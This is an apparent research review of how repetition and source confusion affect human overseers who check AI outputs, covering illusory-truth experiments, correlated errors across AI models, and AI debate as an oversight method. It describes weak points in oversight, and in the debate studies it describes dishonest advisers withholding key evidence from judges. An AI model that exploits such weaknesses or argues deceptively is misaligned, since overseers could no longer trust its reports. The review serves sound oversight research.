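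Her growing trust might also be justified. If the AI repeats things she previously read in good guidelines, its agreement with them is evidence that it is reliable. Her trust is mistaken when a claim is familiar only because the AI, or another system with the same faults, made it before, since the AI would then gain credibility by repeating its own mistakes.

It is unclear how well the finding applies to AI. The participants knew almost nothing about the 40 people except a single statement from each. Overseers may see thousands of answers from one system and learn about many of its mistakes, and those mistakes should matter more to them than a feeling of familiarity. The effect might be stronger when a reviewer starts reviewing a new model, or when she compares two models and one repeats more of what she has recently read.

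### Statements attributed to an AI

Almost none of this evidence comes from statements attributed to an AI. Pillai and Fazio note that studies of the illusory truth effect typically repeat claims word for word and without a specific source. Overseers, however, usually see claims reworded, and they know or once knew where the claims came from.

No experiment found so far has labelled statements as AI-written, repeated them, and measured whether readers came to believe them more. The closest is *Registered report* by Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), which tests whether repetition makes genuine and AI-generated images more credible. Deciding whether an image is genuine is a different task from deciding whether to believe a statement known to come from an AI.

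The effect of repetition on overseers probably depends largely on how they regard AI. If they treat its claims like trivia from an unnamed source, repetition should raise belief by roughly the usual amount. If they think AI is usually wrong, and remember that it wrote the claim, repetition could make them more sceptical. Many overseers probably regard AI as usually right but sometimes badly wrong, and no experiment has measured how repetition affects belief in claims from such a source.

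## Do people mistake one source repeated for several independent ones?

An overseer who repeatedly sees a claim may come to think that several independent sources support it, even if it came from the same AI every time. She could forget that the source was the same, or remember this and still treat each repetition as further support. Experiments have found both mistakes, but their participants were judging opinions, news and product claims rather than checking an AI's work.

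### What independent agreement is worth

Each independent report from a witness who is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds by four, while a copied report adds nothing. If three such witnesses independently say yes, a listener who started with no opinion should put the odds at 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If two of them only quoted the third, the chance of error is 20%, but a listener who mistakes the quotations for separate reports will put it at 1.5%.

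Often the listener can't tell whether the witnesses are independent. Suppose two of them copied the third with probability *s*. All three then say yes with probability 0.8*s* + 0.512(1 − *s*) if the true answer is yes, and 0.2*s* + 0.008(1 − *s*) if it is no. The odds are the first probability divided by the second. If *s* is 50%, the odds are about 6 to 1. If *s* is 10%, they are about 20 to 1, compared with 64 to 1 when there is no copying, so even a small chance of copying removes much of the value of agreement.

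### When one person repeats an opinion

*Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) tested whether one person can make an opinion seem widespread by repeating it. In the first experiment, 177 students read comments from a supposed focus group of New Jersey homeowners about preserving open space. Students who read one comment in favour estimated, on average, that 57% of the state's homeowners supported the policy. The average estimate was 66% among those who read three favourable comments from the same man, and 72% among those who read three from different men.

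Most of the students had not mistaken one man for several. Of the 177, 137 correctly said how many people's comments they had read, and the results were similar among those 137. In another experiment, 305 students read an email from a member of an invented Belgian party. For half of them, the same email appeared three times on the page, as though the software had duplicated it. The repetition raised estimates of support within the party from 38% to 44%. The increase remained among the 271 people who knew that they had read identical copies of one person's message.

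Weaver and colleagues think familiarity causes this mistake. An opinion that someone has heard many times usually has many supporters, so people take its familiarity as a sign of wide support, even when they have heard it from only one person.

They also calculate that one person repeating an opinion was on average 90% as influential as three people each giving it once. This figure seems to compare the average ratings, which would be well above zero even if repetition did nothing. In the New Jersey experiment, repetition by one man raised the estimate by 9 points and three separate speakers raised it by 15, so his repetition had about 60% of their effect. In a smaller experiment, however, 60 students considered whether Napster should hire an outside chief executive. Those who read one employee's case for it three times were as likely to recommend it as those who heard from three employees.

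Knowing what a group thinks seems to protect people, at least briefly, from mistaking one member's repeated opinion for a common one. Repetition did not change students' estimates of how many Republicans wanted a more moderate position on abortion, presumably because they already knew the party's position. But in an experiment at Princeton, where students knew that most of their peers opposed setting up professional schools, the protection disappeared after five minutes of reading an unrelated article. One student's repeated support then raised the estimate of overall student support from 3.55 to 4.37 on a seven-point scale. A reviewer who knows that most guidelines give a lower dose might similarly dismiss an AI's repeated higher figure at first, but later have the impression that it is common.

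These experiments mostly measured how popular an opinion seemed, not whether people believed it. Weaver and colleagues describe earlier work by Harkins and Petty in which three arguments from one student persuaded people no more than one argument did.

### When many reports rely on one expert

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) measured confidence in the claim itself. In their first experiment, they split 240 people into three groups. One group read four invented news articles predicting that Japan's economy would keep improving, each citing a different expert, and one article predicting that it would not. The second group read the same mix, but all four favourable articles cited the same expert. The third group read one article on each side. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the economy would improve.

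Four later experiments, also with 240 people each, changed the material or the procedure. The table shows how many points more confident each group was than people who had read one report on each side.

| Experiment | Four reports, four sources | Four reports, one source |
|---|---|---|
| News about Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax | 12 | 11 |
| Economic news, with a question about the sources before the rating | 14 | 11 |
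| Economic news, among people who had said that separate sources are more believable | 20 | 14 |
| News about a bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

In the experiments on economics, people gave nearly the same weight to four reports of one source as to four separate sources. They could generally pick out the sources they had read about, and the results hardly changed when Yousif and colleagues excluded the people who could not. So people overcounted the source even when they remembered it accurately.

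The fourth experiment is less conclusive than it looks. Before reading, half of the participants said that articles citing separate sources were more believable than articles citing the same one. These participants still showed no reliable difference between the two, but each group had only about 40 of them, and a gap of 6 points could easily have been real.

People may also have had reasons for their answers. If four journalists all choose the same economist, she may be unusually good. The essays were meant to rule this out, since students have little expertise, but Yousif and colleagues accept that readers might have thought the students picked the most persuasive source. Four economists may also have used the same government statistics, so they may not be fully independent either. With the bear, it is much clearer that four witnesses are better than one, and people mostly ignored the repeated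 reports.

Later work supports the idea that people need to see why sources are independent. According to Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"*, the psychologist Saoirse Connor Desai and her colleagues reduced the illusion by explaining how the original sources had used evidence to reach their conclusions. An AI's answer about a maximum dose rarely includes such an explanation. Like the bear, the dose is a settled fact that anyone could look up, but a reader cannot see whether anyone has looked it up.

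People also differ in whether they find independent agreement more convincing. Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, showed 78 American adults mock social media posts about 60 real claims. Almost everyone moved towards the majority view, and more so for claims likely to have a factual answer. Whether the posts shared a source made little difference to most people. Only 23% consistently found independent agreement more convincing, according to Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*.

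Connor Desai and colleagues tested whether people would distinguish one repeated source from several independent ones if the repetition went on for longer. Participants began with one expert for and one against genetically modified crops, then read nine more posts on one side, three at a time. For some participants, every post cited a new expert, while for others the posts kept citing the same one. After the first three extra posts, confidence had risen by about the same amount in both groups. It then kept rising in the group with new experts and levelled off in the other. A second experiment, in which most of the experts opposed the crops, gave the same pattern.

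This suggests that overseers would eventually stop counting an AI's repetitions as new evidence. But the researchers excluded anyone in the one-expert group who later selected more than two experts' names from a list, which removed people who had mistaken one expert for several, the error that matters most here. Participants also saw the posts in a single session, whereas a reviewer may see the same claim weeks apart, among hundreds of others. Confidence in the one-expert group levelled off but did not fall, so people kept the confidence they had gained from the early repetitions.

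### Imagined sources or familiarity?

Repetition makes statements seem truer, and one proposed reason is that people credit each repetition to a different source. Correcting an overseer's memory of who made a claim would remove this effect if that explanation is right, but not if familiarity alone is responsible.

Earlier studies found that people gave higher truth ratings to repeated statements they thought they had also come across outside the experiment. Roggeveen and Johar (2002), in *Perceived Source Variability Versus Familiarity*, point out that an outside source might also have seemed more credible than the experiment. So they used sources that nobody had reason to prefer. Students read testimonials from consumers with common names about invented Australian products. After a 20-minute break, they rated the truth of old and new testimonials.

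In their second experiment, 80 students saw some testimonials twice from the same consumer and others once from each of two consumers. The average truth ratings were 4.30 and 4.29, respectively, on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.87 for new testimonials from one consumer. Repetition therefore raised ratings by about the same amount whether the testimonial came from one consumer or two.

The students did imagine extra sources, however. They said that a testimonial repeated by one consumer had come from 1.36 people on average, compared with 1.10 for a new one. They gave almost the same number, 1.42, when it really had come from two people. They also rated testimonials as slightly more true when they thought more people had given them. This is some evidence for the imagined-source explanation, but the causation could run the other way, since a claim that seems true may seem likely to have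 several supporters.

The third experiment best supports an effect of separate sources. Students saw testimonials three times, either from one consumer group or from three. For implausible testimonials, the average rating on a nine-point scale was 4.19 when new, 4.68 after repetition by one group and 5.24 after repetition by three. Only the difference between 4.19 and 5.24 was statistically reliable. Roggeveen and Johar conclude that multiple sources help when a claim is hard to believe, but they do not report a direct test of three groups against one. The analysis included only about 15 students per condition.

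Pillai and Fazio (2024), in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, criticise both experiments. The second showed the sources again during the truth ratings, so a repetition from the same consumer also looked more like the original. The third compared people who had seen old testimonials with people who had seen new ones, which tends to hide the effect of repetition. Pillai and Fazio therefore ran three larger experiments in which every participant rated both old and new headlines, with no sources shown during the ratings. All the headlines were true, and participants had seen the old ones three times.

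| What varied | New | Same wording or one sharer | Different wordings or three sharers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only (262 people) | 3.64 | 3.84 | 3.81 |
| Number of people sharing it (229 people) | 3.66 | 3.81 | 3.79 |
| Both together (227 people) | 3.64 | 3.81 | 3.82 |

Ratings ran from 1 to 6. Repetition increased belief each time, but neither new wording nor more sharers increased it further. These null results are fairly convincing because, under the researchers' standard assumptions, the data were 8 to 12 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one.

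Participants remembered the sharers poorly, even though each headline appeared beside a photograph of the person sharing it and they were asked to pay attention to who that was. In the second experiment, they recalled an average of 1.92 sharers for headlines shared by one person and 2.11 for headlines shared by three. This is the clearest evidence that people can mistake one source for several. But the third of participants with the best memory for sharers showed the same pattern of belief as everyone else, so this mistake doesn't seem to explain why repetition increased belief.

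In the last experiment, participants also estimated how many social media users would believe each headline. The average estimate was 56% for new headlines. It was 60% for repeated ones, whether one person or three had shared them. This fits Weaver and colleagues' account, in which familiarity makes a claim seem widely accepted.

Pillai and Fazio's results don't show whether separate sources would matter more if people thought the sources had checked the claim. Only 11.5% of participants suggested that the sharers posted headlines because they believed them. An overseer might give more weight to several clinicians, or to several AIs that appeared to have worked out an answer separately.

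On balance, familiarity explains most of the effect when claims recur among other material, as in a review queue. A reviewer who learns that one AI stated a dose all three times it appeared may still find it more believable than a new figure. When reports on one question appear together, as in the experiments on economic news, people can count them directly, and the greater risk is that they count one source several times.

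### How independent are different AIs?

An overseer might ask several AIs to avoid relying on a single one. How much this helps depends on whether the AIs make the same mistakes.

Several recent measurements suggest that they often do. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Weaker models could also have lowered the vote's score, but many of their errors would have cancelled out if they had been independent.

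*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three companies. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison is only approximate, because the human range comes from other research and an event that surprises everyone produces correlated errors in any group.

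Researchers can turn such correlations into an effective number of independent judges. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, a common formula gives

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

The more correlated ten judges are, the fewer independent judges they count as, down to one if the correlation is perfect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten AI judges rating other models' answers were equivalent to only 3.51 independent ones, which matches a correlation of about 0.2. At that level, a panel could never be equivalent to more than about five independent judges, however many of the same kind were added. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives a lower figure of 2.0 to 2.5 for nine models from seven families. However, it used questions on which people often disagree, and the models may be more independent on clearer facts.

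Some pairs of AIs are more independent than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models are more likely to share wrong answers if they come from the same company or have the same architecture. Two closely related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Copies of one model should agree at least as often, apart from random variation between answers. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so they may not be better checks on one another even though they make fewer mistakes.

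*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested models on 500 calculation problems. The strongest correlation between two models' results was 0.65, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations of about 0.38 to 0.54 with most of the others, so a second model can still catch some of the first one's errors. None of these measurements isolates the cause of the shared errors. Similar training data is a likely cause, but models may also make the same errors because a question is hard or one wrong answer is especially plausible. Whatever the cause, shared errors make agreement between models weaker evidence for an overseer.

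### How people respond when AIs agree

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to predict strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters would want to meet again. Participants made a prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and could then change their answer. Small panels of AIs improved accuracy over a single AI, but larger ones brought no further gain. People tended to rely too much on the AIs when most or all of them agreed, and a single dissenting AI reduced this.

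All the AIs in a task were simple models trained on the same 500 cases, and each was right 70% of the time. Participants saw them as separate advisers, much as an overseer might see several chatbots trained on similar text. Tsuchiya and Baba also cite a study in which people did not treat agreement between AIs as a sign of reliability, but that study concerned social issues with no correct answer.

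In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 participants judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants could also see two separate assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI's overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement was no guide to accuracy. Seeing the assessments agree still made people follow the advice more, including when it was wrong. Seeing them disagree had no measurable effect.

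Outside such an experiment, trusting agreement is often sensible. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answering questions could consult two AIs. They switched to the AIs' answer more readily when the two agreed, and were more accurate as a result. An overseer who ignored all agreement between AIs would lose useful evidence. But it is hard to judge how much weight the agreement deserves, because that depends on correlations between the AIs that she can't see from their answers.

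Participants in these three experiments used the AIs' advice while making a decision. None tested whether someone who reads one AI's claim several times later remembers it as coming from several sources. Pillai and Fazio's results suggest this could happen, but a rater who works with only one model can say the claim had one source without remembering anything about it. The mistake is more likely when she reviews several models, or when the claim also reaches her through colleagues and websites without any mention that it came from an AI.

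## Are professional reviewers affected too?

Most of the participants so far were students or online volunteers who judged trivia, adverts or headlines for a few minutes. People who review claims for a living might be less swayed by repetition. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested this with content moderators, who decide which posts online platforms should remove and whose decisions can help train automated filters. Repetition made claims seem truer to moderators too, but the effect on false claims disappeared when moderators judged the claims' accuracy on first reading.

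### What repetition does to content moderators

Lin and colleagues had reasons to expect either result. Moderators see false claims repeatedly, and some former moderators told the news site The Verge that their work had gradually made them doubt aspects of the Holocaust. But people whose job is to scrutinise content might stay alert to falsehood.

In the first experiment, 199 moderators from the outsourcing company TaskUs took part during a work shift. Most were in India or the Philippines, and all had worked for the company for at least three months. They rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. After filling out some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of the same headlines and 32 new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

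They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, against 45.3% of the new ones, a difference of 3.2 percentage points. The paper's abstract describes this as a 7.1% increase in belief in false claims, but 7.1% is the relative increase, and it covers true and false headlines together. On the rating scale, repetition added 0.10 points, whereas true headlines scored 0.66 points higher than false ones. The effect of reading a headline once before was therefore about 15% as large as the difference between true and false headlines.

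Repetition raised the ratings of true and false headlines by about the same amount, so it did not measurably change how well moderators told the two apart. The harm depends on which claims are repeated. If most of the claims a reviewer sees again are correct, believing them slightly more will make her slightly more accurate. But if an AI makes the same mistake in many answers, she will also see false claims repeatedly.

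Lin and colleagues then tested whether having people rate the accuracy of headlines first would reduce the effect of repetition. In surveys of 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines, some participants first rated how interesting the headlines were and others first rated how accurate they were. The researchers repeated this with 239 TaskUs moderators who had not taken part before. The table shows how many points repetition added to the later accuracy ratings of false headlines.

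| Participants | After rating interest | After rating accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| General public, India | +0.11 | −0.03 |
| General public, Philippines | +0.12 | −0.05 |
| Content moderators | +0.09 | about −0.06 |

The −0.06 is 0.09 minus 0.15, the estimated difference between the two groups of moderators. The difference between the groups was statistically reliable in all three samples.

The result for moderators is the least certain of the three, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.02 to 0.28 points. Of the 289 moderators who began, 50 dropped out, and the researchers do not know which task those 50 had. Among those who finished, 134 had rated interest and 105 had rated accuracy. If the researchers assigned people evenly, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 7% of the time, so more people may have abandoned the accuracy task. If those people were less careful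 than the ones who stayed, the remedy would seem more effective than it is. But the two surveys showed no sign of uneven dropout and gave the same result, so the protection is probably real.

In these experiments, moderators' training did not automatically protect them. It is unclear how much their ordinary work affects their beliefs, because the instruction to rate interest may have drawn their attention away from accuracy. The headlines also came from news outlets and fact-checking sites, not from an AI, and moderators saw each one again within the same session. Lin and colleagues did not ask the moderators where they had seen the headlines, so the results don't show whether moderators forget sources or credit the wrong ones. The results concern the second link, in which a claim persists and becomes more believable.

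### Judging truth at first reading

Many overseers already judge whether claims are true as they read them, which is what Lin and colleagues' remedy requires. If this protects them, their risk is lower than it appears from experiments in which people only read statements or rated how interesting they were.

The meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues supports this. Repetition raised belief by 0.42 standard deviations when people's first task had nothing to do with truth, and by 0.47 when they only read or listened. When they had judged truth at first reading, the effect was 0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.23, so there may have been no effect. Isenbart and Nadarevic, in *When Repetition Fails to Increase Perceived Truth*, describe this early judgment as the only change to the standard experiment that has reliably prevented the effect. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy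 focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, found a similar pattern with news headlines. They had 575 people rate either the interest or the truthfulness of headlines, and repetition later increased belief only among those who had rated interest. In the first of their two experiments, however, the difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

Just knowing that some claims are false seems to help less. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, the effect was 0.34 when researchers warned participants before they read the statements that some were false, and 0.44 when they did not, but this difference was not statistically reliable. Overseers' general knowledge that AIs make mistakes may therefore protect them less than deciding whether each claim is true.

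Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, suggest that judging truth works by making people consult what they know. In four experiments, participants read statements, rated either how interesting or how true they were, and later rated the truth of these and new statements. The researchers focused on false statements such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard". In the last two experiments, with 68 and 89 participants, a final quiz tested which of the correct facts each person knew. One group gave its final truth ratings straight away and the other after two days.

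The table shows how many points repetition added to the ratings of false statements on a six-point scale.

| First task | Final rating | Person knew the correct fact | Person did not know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating interest | Straight away | +0.29 | +0.14 |
| Rating truth | Straight away | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| Rating interest | Two days later | +0.20 | +0.14 |
| Rating truth | Two days later | −0.09 | +0.17 |

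All the increases were statistically reliable, but neither decrease was. People who had rated how interesting the claims were became more inclined to believe the leopard claim, even if they knew that the cheetah was faster. Judging whether the claims were true prevented this increase in belief only for claims that people knew enough to reject.

This would be a serious limitation for oversight, because reviewers most need protection from errors they can't recognise. If the reviewer in the dose example had known the correct maximum, judging whether the answer was true would have protected her, but she would probably have rejected the answer anyway.

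However, a 2025 experiment by Bell and colleagues suggests that judging truth can also help people who know nothing about the subject. Participants (519 people) judged the truth of statements about invented products, which nobody could have known about. About a minute after finishing, they rated repeated statements no truer than new ones. Bell and colleagues suggest that people store a "true" or "false" tag with each statement they judge, and sometimes retrieve it later instead of relying on how familiar the statement feels. But such tags should also have protected Brashier and colleagues' participants from claims they knew nothing about, so the two results remain hard to reconcile.

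Tags would also preserve people's mistaken verdicts. Isenbart and Nadarevic found that people tended to stick to their first rating of a statement, although this did not explain why repetition made statements seem less true in their experiment. A reviewer who guesses that a dose is correct might later remember judging it correct but forget that she was guessing. She would then believe she had verified a claim whose only source was the AI.

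Arcos, Hausman and Storm (2023), in *The Potential Benefits of Truth Checking as a Learning Activity*, compared people who were told immediately whether statements were true with people who guessed first and were then told. Guessing improved learning in only one of three experiments. It also took longer and made people more likely to think that false information was true, even though they had been given the answer. An overseer who forms an opinion before looking up a claim might have the same problem, although people may remember an answer better when they look it up than when an experimenter gives it to them.

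It is less clear whether judging truth helps people keep a source's poor reputation in mind. Bell and colleagues' participants had seen some of the statements labelled as advertising, and in the final test they rated these slightly less true than the other repeated statements. The researchers take this as a sign that people had retained their earlier judgments. But the difference was about as small in the companion experiment, where people only read the statements, and there it narrowly missed statistical significance. In both experiments, the label had little influence once it was no longer shown.

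### How long the protection lasts

Ye and colleagues write that the benefit of judging whether claims are true disappears after about two days. The experiments don't show the timing that precisely. In Brashier and colleagues' study, judging truth still protected participants after two days from claims that contradicted something they knew, and it never protected them from other claims.

*Initial judgment task and delay of the final validity-rating task* (Nadarevic and Erdfelder, 2014) provides the clearest evidence that the protection from judging truth at first reading fades. When people had made this judgment, repetition had no effect on their ratings ten minutes later, but it did after a week. Ye and colleagues did not have enough comparable studies to test whether the protection depends on the delay, and Lin and colleagues tested moderators only within one session.

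Knowledge may explain why protection sometimes lasts. Someone who knows that the cheetah is the fastest land animal can use that fact again next month, but someone who only guessed that a claim was false has to rely on remembering the guess, and that memory could fade within days. If so, protection would last longest where overseers are already well informed.

The reviewer in the dose example judged the first answer without knowing the correct dose, and she didn't see the figure again until three weeks later. On this evidence, her first judgement would probably no longer protect her by then. Looking up the dose at the time might have worked better because it would have given her knowledge to use later, but these experiments tested judgements that people made from memory.

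Professional reviewers may also be more likely to believe claims they only think they have seen before. A reviewer who has read thousands of similar answers has many chances to mistake a new claim for one she has already reviewed. *On the relationship between recognition judgments and truth judgments* (Nadarevic and Erdfelder, 2025) reports three experiments in which people rated statements as truer if they believed they had seen them before. The ratings were more strongly related to this belief than to whether people had actually seen the statements. However, people may have thought they had seen a statement partly because it seemed true, so the belief did not necessarily cause the higher ratings.

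### Which oversight tasks involve judging truth

Fact-checking requires overseers to judge whether claims are true, but many other oversight tasks don't. A rater may decide which of two answers has the friendlier tone, a moderator may check whether a post breaks a rule against harassment, and an auditor may check whether reports follow a template. Lin and colleagues mention reports suggesting that moderators don't always put accuracy first.

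Checking format may draw attention further from a claim's meaning than any other review task. In a similar task, Ly, Bernstein and Newman (2024), in *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect*, had people read trivia claims and decide whether an underlined word had fewer than three vowels. Repetition still made the claims seem truer.

The table matches some oversight tasks with the closest experimental task. The matches are rough because nobody ran these experiments on the oversight tasks themselves.

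| Oversight task | Closest task in an experiment | Later effect of repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether a claim is correct | Rating its truth | Little or none the same day, but present after a week |
| Choosing the more engaging answer | Rating interest | Claims seemed truer, including to moderators |
| Sorting answers by topic or policy category | Sorting trivia by topic | Claims seemed truer, and still slightly so after a month |
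| Checking spelling or format | Counting vowels in a word | Claims seemed truer, though sometimes by less than after plain reading |

Even an overseer who has to judge accuracy may not judge every claim. Participants in these experiments rated one short statement at a time, but a single AI answer can contain dozens of claims. A reviewer might check only the two that look doubtful and give the whole answer one score, without judging the claims that seemed plausible.

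Judging each claim's truth also takes time. Brashier and colleagues' participants spent an average of 5.63 seconds on a statement when they rated its truth and 4.09 seconds when they rated its interest. Over 1,000 claims, the difference would add up to about 26 minutes. Claims the overseer has to look up would take much longer.

### Does expertise help?

Experts can check a claim in their field against more facts, but they may not do so unless prompted. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) challenged the common assumption that repetition cannot make people believe something they know to be false, and the leopard experiments gave the same result for people who had only rated interest. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes the explanation that people rely on familiarity first. Its results favour a model in which people consult their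 knowledge first, which should make experts safer within their own field.

Some people seem to use their knowledge without a prompt. Brashier and colleagues describe earlier work in which repeating the leopard claim did not sway older adults. In Lin and colleagues' second experiment with moderators, repetition also had somewhat less effect on older moderators, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. It is unclear whether professional experience would have the same benefit as age.

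Having more at stake may not protect reviewers either. Ye and colleagues cite research in which repetition increased belief even when people had a financial incentive to be accurate. Moderators who scored higher on a measure of open-minded, analytic thinking were better at telling true headlines from false ones, but Lin and colleagues found little evidence that this trait reliably reduced the effect of repetition.

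People differ in how much repetition affects them, but the usual short test is too noisy to identify who is less susceptible. In *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025) collected far more data, an average of 200 truth judgements per person from 543 people over 33 days, and found substantial differences between people, which they describe as trait-like. An employer could perhaps identify less susceptible reviewers, but only with long and repeated testing, and those reviewers might still forget where claims came from.

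Lin and colleagues call for similar experiments with professional fact-checkers. Fact-checkers would be a useful comparison because their job is to judge truth, whereas moderators also enforce other rules. They also look claims up, so they learn about the subject as well as whether the claim is true. Clinicians who check an AI's medical answers would have some of the same advantages within their specialty. A heart specialist who knows the usual dose of a heart drug can reject a wrong figure each time she sees it, but she may be as easily misled as a layperson about a drug she never prescribes.

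### Workload, time pressure and fatigue

The experiments mostly do not support the idea that repetition influences people more when a heavy workload leaves them less time to think about what they read.

Ly and colleagues expected their vowel-counting task to increase the effect of repetition by distracting people from the question of truth. It made no difference in their first experiment and reduced the effect in the next two. In the third experiment, with 162 students, repetition raised truth ratings by 1.26 points on a six-point scale without the vowel task. The increase was 0.77 points when students counted vowels while first reading the claims, 0.79 when they counted while judging them, and 0.36 when they did both. One explanation is that people who were busy counting took in less of what the claims meant, so the claims felt less familiar later. Repetition also tended to have more influence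 on people who were better at the vowel task, who may have had attention to spare.

Distraction doesn't necessarily make overseers safer, though, because it also made students in the fame experiments forget where they had read a name. It could therefore make fewer AI claims seem believable but leave the overseer less able to identify the ones that do. Ly and colleagues did not test memory for sources, so their results don't show which effect matters more.

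Time pressure does not seem to increase the effect of repetition either. Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021), in *Judging fast and slow*, predicted that hurried people would rely more on how easy a statement felt to read, but found no such increase in three experiments. Time pressure did make people worse at telling true news from false in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, a study in which people rated three headlines a day for two weeks, sometimes under a time limit. Without the limit, they rated true news 1.09 points more accurate than false news on a five-point scale. With it, the gap shrank by about a quarter, to about 0.82 points. A hurried reviewer is therefore more likely to accept a wrong dose even the first time she sees it.

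These studies provide little evidence about fatigue. Ly and colleagues' first and third experiments lasted about 25 minutes each, while a reviewer may work through a queue all day. Fatigue could matter most by changing how she reads. If she starts the day judging whether each claim is true and ends it skimming for obvious problems, she will lose the protection that judging provides, even though her official task has not changed.

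## Could source confusion mislead the human judge of a debate between AIs?

Overseers may increasingly have to judge answers that they lack the knowledge or time to check. One proposed solution is AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides which is right. The judge has to weigh what each debater quotes, what each claims without quoting, and what she already believes. No published debate study seems to have measured whether judges confuse these sources, so the closest evidence comes from experiments with mock jurors.

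### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AIs each state an answer to a question, then take turns making short statements. A human then picks the winner. Training rewards each AI for winning, and therefore for exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

In their example, two AIs debate where a person should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have forgotten about the passport, but the debater who benefits from mentioning it will bring it up.

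In theory, the judge needs to remember very little. Suppose an AI states how many prime numbers are below about a million, and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong. The opponent names that half, and the first AI has to split it in the same way. After about 20 rounds, a single number remains, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

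In experiments with human judges, though, the judge usually reads a whole transcript and weighs everything in it. In a common version, the debaters argue over a question about a long story that they can read but the judge can't. This imitates an AI that knows more than its overseer. The debaters can quote from the story, and software marks the quotations that match the text. Irving and colleagues had stressed that debate works only if debaters cannot fake what they reveal. For example, two AIs can't usefully debate the result of a coin toss if nobody shows the coin.

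### Four sources for one verdict

Suppose the reviewer in the dose example judges a debate about whether adults can take 80 milligrams of a drug a day. The debaters can read a long clinical guideline that she can't see. She would have to distinguish four sources:

| Source | Example | What it tells her |
|---|---|---|
| Verified quotation | "Some trial patients received 80 mg" | The guideline contains these words |
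| Debater's paraphrase | The guideline accepts 80 mg | How the debater wants her to read the guideline |
| Debater's bare assertion | Most specialists prescribe 80 mg | Very little, since a debater on this side might say it whether or not it was true |
| Her own prior knowledge | She thinks she has read 80 mg before | It depends on where she read it |

Suppose the judge initially considers limits of 40 and 80 milligrams equally likely, and the other debater produces a verified quotation that makes 40 four times as likely as 80. She should now be 80% confident in the lower limit, and the assertion about specialists should barely change this. But if she misremembers that assertion as an equally strong quotation for the higher limit, the two cancel out and her confidence falls to 50%.

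The paraphrase may be even easier to mistake for a quotation, because it concerns the same passage and comes from the same debater.

A transcript can show the judge which words are quotations, but not where her prior knowledge came from. If an AI gave her a figure of 80 milligrams before the debate and she misremembers it as coming from a guideline, she will think the guideline independently supports a debater who gives the same figure. If that debater is a copy of the same AI, she is counting one source twice.

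### How well people judge debates

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the hidden-story test with 19 people, most of them student debaters, who took turns debating and judging. It compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half of the time. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

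The software helped judges keep track of sources by highlighting genuine quotations in yellow and listing them beside the transcript in the order they appeared in the story. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and revealed only 3.5% of the story. When GPT-4 argued in place of humans, debate had no advantage over consultancy (78% against 80%). GPT-4 also quoted only about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters.

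Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their 21 trained judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, compared with 60% when people saw only the question and the possible answers. Judges saw each quotation labelled as verified or unverified, and had instructions to trust only verified ones. Of the 16 judges who answered a questionnaire, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations.

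They were probably right to do so. In a separate test with AI judges, accuracy was highest when debaters could only quote, and it fell when they could only argue. The debaters' own words therefore tended to help the side with the wrong answer. A human judge who later remembered those words as part of the quotation would lose some of the protection that quotations provide.

Even genuine quotations can mislead a judge. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, single advisers quoted more new text per round than debaters did, yet judges made more mistakes with the advisers. In 52% of those mistakes, the judge had failed to get a dishonest adviser to reveal the key evidence.

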